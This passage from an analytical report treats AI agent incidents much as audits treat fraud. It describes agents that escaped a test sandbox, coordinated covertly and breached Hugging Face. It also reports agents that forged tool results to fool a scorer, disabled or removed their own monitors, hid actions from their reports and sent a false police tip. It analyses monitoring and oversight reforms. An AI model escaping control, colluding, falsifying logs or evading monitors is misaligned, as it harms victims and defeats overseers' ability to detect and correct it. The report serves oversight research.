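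All of this is self-reported in OpenAI's own publications, much as the NSAself-reported its list of completed security measures. An outsider would need to inspect the alerts and the teams' responses to know whether the system works as described.

### One million runs

The size of the task helps to explain why OpenAI uses several stages. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs in a month and 10 of them contain a serious unauthorised action. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs, or about 1,000. The share of its alerts that are real is

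9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Of every 112 alerts, 111 are false alarms because, as with the polygraph, the base rate is low. If each alert takes 15 minutes to review, the month's alerts take about 252 hours. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may start closing alerts by habit, as staff did at Société Générale and UBS.

A more thorough AI model could then reread every flagged run before a person sees it. In this example, it forwards 8 of the 9 bad runs and 2% of the harmless ones.

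| Stage | Bad runs remaining | Harmless runs remaining | Share that are bad | Human review time if people start here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% | 250,000 hours |
| After the first monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| After the second review | 8 | 20 | 29% | 7 hours |

The reviewers' work falls by 97%, and more than a quarter of the runs they read are now real cases. Even if the extra stage costs 100 times as much per run as the first monitor, it adds only about 10% to the total cost of monitoring because it handles so few runs. It also misses one more case, which brings the total missed to two.

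The gain depends on the second model recognising the first one's mistakes. If both misread the same harmless commands as attacks, the second might pass on 20% of the false alarms instead of 2%, and people would have to review 208 alerts. Both could also miss the same misconduct if they relied on a chain of thought that left it out. The two models would share fewer errors if the second also checked the logs of the systems the agent used.

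No later stage can catch the bad run if the first monitor did not flag it. Random audits would hardly help, since reading 1,000 of the unflagged runs would give only about a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. The company could learn more by planting 100 known bad runs among the real ones and counting how many the monitor flags. This would estimate the monitor's catch rate for the kinds of misconduct the testers had thought of.

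## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face: April to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until nine days after it began. By then, some of its staff had known for almost eight weeks that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.

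The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a flag, a piece of secret data, from the program it attacks. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure the full ability of its models. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents could still fetch software from an internal package store, and they used that store to exchange messages and to escape the sandbox.

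Most of the chronology is OpenAI's own account, taken from the technical report it published on 26 August 2026. Outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July, but did not assess how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

### Seven signals

The last column of the table counts the days from each signal to 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

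| Date | Signal | Who saw it and what they concluded | Who did not know | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a stray file to the package store | Apparently nobody | All staff | 91 |
| 12 May | An agent left a message asking other agents for a missing file | Apparently nobody | All staff | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package store | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access; OpenAI does not give its conclusion | Leaders of incident response | 55 |
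| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Leaders of incident response | 23 |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the package store | Responders found an administrator-level break-in and repaired the store; tests resumed on 7 July | Leaders of incident response, about the messages | 16 |
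| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | Both companies, about the culprit | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping runs, but saw no link to Hugging Face | Hugging Face, until the next day | 1 |

OpenAI does not list who received each warning. The entries about its leaders rely on its statement that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to those responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July.

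OpenAI seems to have found the single stray file from April only through a retrospective review, a search of stored records for actions that nobody noticed when they happened. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in early August the company's staff still dated the start of the affair to 7 May. The technical report dates the first known file 17 days earlier.

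Agents began leaving the messages during training tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the documents through the package store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this and added their own.

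By 26 May, agents had used information from this message board to help them reach the internet. That same day, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, other agents created a repository on the site. They used the accounts of people who had accidentally exposed their access tokens online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

The alert of 27 June was probably the best opportunity to stop the agents. The responders did not yet know that agents had gained administrator control of the package store the day before, but they correctly worked out that agents were using it as a message board and a route through the network. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff thought the run could continue. ExploitGym requires agents to attack computers, so misconduct may have looked like ordinary work on the test, much as Leeson's managers at Barings mistook signs of unauthorised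 trading for signs of success.

The run went on for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the store late on 4 July. Responders then took the store offline, withdrew the agents' access and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They closed the routes that agents had used, but OpenAI restarted its tests with models that had learned to look for such routes. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. That afternoon they started a new message board using a different method.

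OpenAI had records that the agents had not erased, and its staff had read some of them, but its response failed, as the banks' did when they explained away alerts about Kerviel and Adoboli. Duration alone does not show this failure, because staff noticed the messaging about two weeks after it began, which is fast by the standards of human fraud, but OpenAI took almost eight more weeks to shut the agents down.

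### Nine days to make the connection

On 10 July an agent found working access tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts and shared them on the board. Agents first obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then cut off their access.

As a customer, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the announcement, to find out whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were attacking its internal systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

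On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account, so the two companies were in effect comparing their records.

OpenAI found the credentials while investigating its own alert, so it might have recognised them without Hugging Face's announcement. But it did not detect the break-in while it was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate, and the dates support that judgement, since OpenAI learned of its part in the attack about a week after it ended. By then somebody had already alerted the FBI, according to people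 familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### Fooling a check that did not exist

The most detailed evidence of what the agents were trying to do comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. About 1,200 of them found the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

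OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the main motive. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without attacking the target program, and they could have submitted those flags for a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

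OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive one. They turned to Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding the scorer's code or records of other agents' runs. Because they believed they would be audited, they were deterred from simply handing in the flags, but they also had a reason to attack the audit.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 of the agents mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned a solution or other agents' runs. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or runs for about 30%. These percentages are rough because an AI model made the classifications, the investigators had little time to check them, and an agent might want another agent's transcript for either purpose. Still, the finding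 that agents already had the flags makes it unlikely that most attacked Hugging Face just to steal answers.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help others deceive the scorer. One agent acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. An agent that had concluded its own task was hopeless could therefore continue in order to help the group.

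### Hundreds of witnesses and no tip

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a system the agents had broken into, but dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). Such objections seldom changed the outcome, and over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began joined in.

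Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, less than 0.5% of the total, and none of them tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task or that they had no way to reach anyone. Others treated the message board as the proper authority. After seeing a private key in some logs, one agent posted an urgent call for containment on the board, where only other agents would read it.

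Among people, tips are the most common way in which fraud comes to light. The agents' silence is remarkable given how many of them knew about the attack. If each of the 700 participants had had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one warning would have been

1 − 0.995^700 ≈ 97%

The real chance must have been much lower, or the agents' decisions were not independent. The agents were nearly all copies of one model with the same training, so if one copy would not report, hundreds more would add little protection. Giving agents an obvious reporting channel might help, but nobody tested that here.

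The count depends on AI because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. The investigators delegated most of the search to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but say they could not rule it out. They did find mistakes and a tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. A few missed cases would not change the broad finding, because a successful warning to OpenAI's staff would presumably have left other traces.

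### Whether the agents falsified the logs

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those they examined. In one test, a transcript shows an agent running a command that should have printed REAL, but the recorded output is SPOOFTEST. All the false results they found were small and obvious, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing them. The agents also wanted to rewrite earlier entries, but the investigators found no sign that they succeeded.

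The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one known case and more skilful forgeries would be harder to find.

OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict the investigators' finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained false results.

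Both statements can be true if OpenAI's is narrow in scope. It appears in a passage about how models gamed their tasks in training, whereas the 96 transcripts come from tests in July. Both could also be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log that the agents could not influence. However, Wijk and colleagues guessed that if OpenAI had used a scorer to check for cheating, the scorer would have read transcripts like those they received, rather than a separate log.

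A third possibility is that the agents fed false information into the log rather than altering it once stored. At Daiwa, Iguchi replaced the custodian's statements before the bank's inspectors saw them. An inspector could have locked those papers away and truthfully said that nobody had tampered with the file, although its figures were wrong. Similarly, the logging software may have stored each result exactly as received, including a forged one.

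So OpenAI's statement may be accurate, but it does not establish that every transcript shows what the agents did. The company could find out by comparing the 96 transcripts with logs from the machines that carried out the commands, if the agents had not controlled those machines too. In their report, the investigators could not ask about the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's version before both came out.

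The investigators found no attempts by the agents to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, even though the agents had more control over these than over the tool results. The agents openly described their forgeries in their reasoning, and seem to have assumed that the scorer would read only their actions. A reader who compared the reasoning with the recorded results could have exposed many of the forgeries. This method might not work as well on later agents if they expect somebody to read their reasoning.

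### Why the agents looked for a way round

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up far more often than the others:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, which gave those that had tried every legitimate approach time to look for others.

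According to Wijk and colleagues, the creators of ExploitGym estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked through the specified flaw. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, some 70 more than the 198 without a correct answer. If the estimate is right, models must have obtained flags in unintended ways for at least 70 tasks, and for more if any of those 198 were possible. OpenAI would have counted those answers as correct because it did not check the method.

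Training had rewarded similar shortcuts. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time. It was also rewarded. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, such unauthorised probing became more frequent as training continued, as one would expect if the rewards were teaching the behaviour.

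The package store made it easy for these agents to find each other. OpenAI had given many of them the same login, so they could see traces of one another's work and leave files for others to read. Shared logins also make misconduct harder to trace, because the store's log would record only the common account and not which agent used it. OpenAI removed the shared login on 5 and 6 July, but agents found another way to communicate within three days.

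OpenAI's evidence does not show which of these causes mattered most, but it suggests that an agent's instructions and surrounding software matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the setup from its public products. Wijk and colleagues say that the original instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether it clearly limited what the agents were allowed to do to other systems.

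### Would the new monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims the monitoring it introduced after the attack would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is plausible. The breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and several serious events came well before it:

| Event | Time, UTC | Hours before the breach |
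|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet from the rebuilt environment | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 |
| Agents started a new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 |
| Agents ran code in another organisation's online workspace | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 |
| Agents shared tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 |

A monitor that promptly detected any of the first three events would have satisfied OpenAI's claim. The agents' reasoning was also unusually explicit. One responded to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and then said it had found other agents. OpenAI reports that an automatic reviewer from its public products, which checks risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tested runs.

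The claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would handle a new incident. OpenAI does not say which event would have triggered the page, how it tested the system or how many false alarms the same settings would produce. It developed the system after learning what the July attack looked like, and says that hindsight improved its retrospective searches for this kind of behaviour. A bank that already knew Kerviel's methods could also have designed a report to catch him. A fairer test would mix the July transcripts with ordinary ones, keep the settings fixed and count the catches and false alarms. It would also include examples of misconduct that the developers had not seen.

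Even a warning a full day before the breach could have come too late for the other organisation. By 04:38 on 10 July, agents had been running code in its workspace for about 20 hours. A page would also not have stopped the agents unless somebody acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security alert led staff to the right test and the right message board, but they let the run continue.

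Reading agents' logs does not require an elaborate new system. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that analysing them was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI has more logs than people could read, but even a search for agents addressing one another might have found the board in May. It was harder to ensure that anyone who found it could get the work stopped.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

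In June, the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false.

Under this rule, the events of 27 June should have led to a pause. The responders had established that the scanning and the message board were real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false positive. But they might have argued that network attacks were acceptable in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's procedure will need to distinguish false alerts from alerts about real activity that seems tolerable. Otherwise, staff could avoid a pause by judging the activity tolerable.

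The rule would also have shortened the response on 19 July if it had covered that day's alert. The alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for pages from its chain-of-thought monitors. Under the rule, the teams would have had to pause by 13:03 at the latest, allowing 30 minutes for the page and another 30 to investigate. A pause that worked would have prevented agents from reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43.

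Several related reforms address the confusion between May and July. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must report upwards, including unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. It plans to specify which teams join the response and who can pause work, isolate systems or tell outsiders. It is also building tools that could halt every run of a particular test at once, and end a test automatically if the people paged do not answer. If these reforms had been in place on 26 May, the team that saw the messages would have been required to report them and would have had someone to report them to.

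Many of these measures were still under development when OpenAI announced them. The 30-minute rule will be hard to sustain if the monitor often sends false pages. If it sent ten a week and staff could rule out eight within half an hour, the other two would stop work unnecessarily, and researchers waiting for results would have a motive to ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI has given no figures for false pages or for how often a page leads to a pause.

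## AI incidents found late and the move to outside investigation: July to December 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their stored records for other unauthorised actions by their agents and found some that were months old. By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Most of what the public knew about such incidents came from the companies whose agents had caused them, which led to calls for outside investigators.

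### How late the incidents came to light

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. It had found the breaches by reviewing old transcripts. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, traces the tests back to April. More cases followed:

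| Incident | Date of the act | Discovery | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | By 30 July, in Anthropic's review of old transcripts | 30 July |
| An agent acted without permission on the portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme | June | By 10 September | 10 September, when the government was told |
| An OpenAI agent left its sandbox and used an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, by OpenAI | Late September |
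| An OpenAI agent switched off safety alerts | 3 October | By 20 October, by OpenAI | 20 October |
| An OpenAI agent removed its own monitor | 6 October | By 20 October, by OpenAI | 20 October |
| Claude models sent a false tip to the police and visa forms to the State Department | Before October | By October | October |

Google also had an incident in May during a test of its Gemini model. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that Meta has reported rogue agents on a smaller scale.

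Some of these actions were hard for the victims to recognise. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian account of a Bloomberg story, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police web form about a murder. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who fitted the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Other agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which the State Department did not process. Anthropic considered these cases less serious than the earlier break-ins. But a police officer who reads an anonymous tip has little reason to suspect that an AI model wrote it, so the police may depend on the developer to discover this and tell them.

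Once an incident is discovered, there can be a second delay before the affected organisation is told. For the Medicare portal, the time to discovery and this second delay together lasted at least 72 days. The second delay is easier to avoid, because somebody already knows that the victim should be changing passwords or checking its files. In 1995, Daiwa's managers waited about two months before telling the Federal Reserve about their trader's confession.

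Quick discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone stops the agent promptly. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company detected the escape of 20 September within minutes but let the training run continue for two hours, until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI's new procedure should have limited the delay to one hour.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested this claim. If the figures are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for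 an industry-wide problem.

### What a search of old transcripts can find

A review can uncover an action months later if somebody stored a record of it and the searchers know what to look for. Wijk and colleagues had difficulty with both conditions when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search missed most of the agents on the message board. For their last visit, OpenAI searched for the board's name and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

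The investigators then checked the larger set against the board, which was in effect a reconciliation. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough for this. If 3% of the messages came from missing agents, the chance of drawing 100 messages without finding one of theirs would be

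0.97^100 ≈ 5%

so if the investigators had traced all 100, a gap of more than 3% would have been unlikely. The check provides no information about agents that communicated only through other channels. Many transcripts also had small pieces missing, which reduced the investigators' coverage to a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

An action that destroys its own record is harder to find. Some agents tried to cause a restart that would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. The investigators found only failed attempts, but a successful one might have left no record. They thought it unlikely that any attempt had succeeded, because the agents had such a long history of failing.

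Two OpenAI agents interfered with monitoring in October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat service and treated this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. Once monitoring is off, finding out what an agent did depends on other logs.

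An agent's final report can also leave out unauthorised actions. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and omitted the spending from its report. Investigators would miss the spending if they searched only final reports, but they would find it by comparing the wallet's balance before and after the task.

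Using AI to read the transcripts introduces its own errors. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". A human auditor would make the same mistake by accepting an accomplice's approval as authorisation.

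Reviewing everything would also be expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, reviewing a million runs would cost about $300 million. Most runs would be far cheaper to review because these transcripts were exceptionally long, but a company would still have to choose which ones to examine closely.

### Six days at OpenAI

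On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research. The three investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but they found gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not access the model either.

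OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

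METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but accepted the computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators could state whether a redaction mattered, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

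Commenters objected to these terms under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong. One praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and refuse access next time. This commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Another commenter thought the investigators should have asked to include the period when the attack was planned, and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused.

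Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a federal body similar to the National Transportation Safety Board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their plan. The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Companies would probably fear an unlimited search of their secrets, so the plan would allow an investigation only after a defined trigger, confine it to the incident and legally protect some confidential information. Such a body could have examined what happened in May and June, as well as July, without OpenAI's consent.

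METR explained its own reasons in a footnote to the report. It relies on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from sharing information about serious incidents. The investigators acknowledged that these concerns had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, but said they stood by their conclusions.

An unpaid investigator who needs the company's permission for the next inquiry still has something to lose, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories hired them. But refusing the terms would probably have left outsiders knowing much less about how the agents coordinated the attack and why they joined it. Accepting them was probably the better choice while nobody could compel OpenAI to open its records.

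### Finding out why an agent did it

METR wants companies to do more than reconstruct events. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposes that they log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against the intentions of its developer or user, then investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report published in May.

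An investigation would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they tried to deceive anyone. It would then look for causes in training. Researchers would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models in similar situations. They would also search the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. The most thorough investigation would include retraining without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

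*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the possible causes of an incident into three types. System causes include the agent's training data, contextual causes include malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and cognitive causes include misunderstanding a request.

The distinction matters for the agent that switched off the alerts on 3 October, because OpenAI does not know whether its agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Researchers could give the agent the same job many times, with and without the instruction not to send messages. If it left the alerts on whenever the instruction was absent, a misunderstanding would be more likely. If it often switched them off anyway, researchers would have reason to look at its training. They cannot run this test from a press report because they need access to the model.

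Companies contribute to public databases of AI incidents voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought, so the databases are of limited use to investigators. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. METR's proposal still depends on the company noticing an incident and logging it. Investigators would learn little from a log that contained only embarrassing cases outsiders already knew about.

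### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. METR and Redwood had already tried such an arrangement at OpenAI during the summer, separately from their work on the attack.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators see | What they can publish |
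|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Training, staff and deployment, with access comparable to an employee's | Not settled when Anthropic announced the arrangement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request the removal of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

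With this kind of access, the summer pilot's researchers, one from each organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A search of old transcripts can't be relied on to reveal such a flaw, especially if no agent has used it yet. OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had corrected the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. UBS's internal auditors similarly relied on documents to close a finding, without testing the remedy.

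Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose the joint business as well as its fee if it upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but Anthropic would still decide whom to admit.

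On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether they have tried, and whether anyone could detect it. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity during training.

Apollo's terms are better than the summer pilot's in one respect, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

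Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce will see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance, and METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these restrictions are stated in the announcements.

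Some limits are reasonable, because evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival and a published description of a security flaw could help an attacker. OpenAI could address both concerns by controlling devices and delaying publication, as it partly did in the pilot, where the evaluators' computers never left the building. Letting OpenAI choose which employees evaluators interview is harder to justify. If an evaluator could interview ten employees picked at random from those who handled an incident, OpenAI could still protect its secrets but could not predict whose account the evaluator would hear.

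OpenAI presents the November assessments as fulfilling its commitments under an accord it signed with five other technology companies at the White House on 29 September. The signatories agreed to strengthen internal controls, appoint an external auditor and create a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes this as self-policing. The accord has no legal force. A company that restricted its auditor too tightly might face public criticism, but the accord gives nobody the power to overrule it.

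### Who has to report an incident

Federal law gave no agency a clear duty to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, and called for it to become mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October. Congress was unlikely to pass a safety law before the November election, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

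METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. He said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In October, after Anthropic's disclosures about government websites, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify victims and deal with incidents involving their models. This should help victims hear sooner once a company finds an incident, but it can't help with incidents the company hasn't found.

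California already had a reporting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody could therefore fall outside the definition. The state keeps the reports confidential and is to publish anonymised summaries.

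The same law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not list outside research groups among those recipients. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, allegedly for sharing confidential information with such a group. The researchers said they believed the company had dismissed them for advocating safety and that its stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information, that there had been a further breach of trust, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

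The public evidence does not show who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expects other employees to speak less freely either way. Companies could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to let staff show relevant records to an embedded evaluator without a manager's approval. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI selects the staff who speak to the evaluators.

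## Which controls on people work on AI agents

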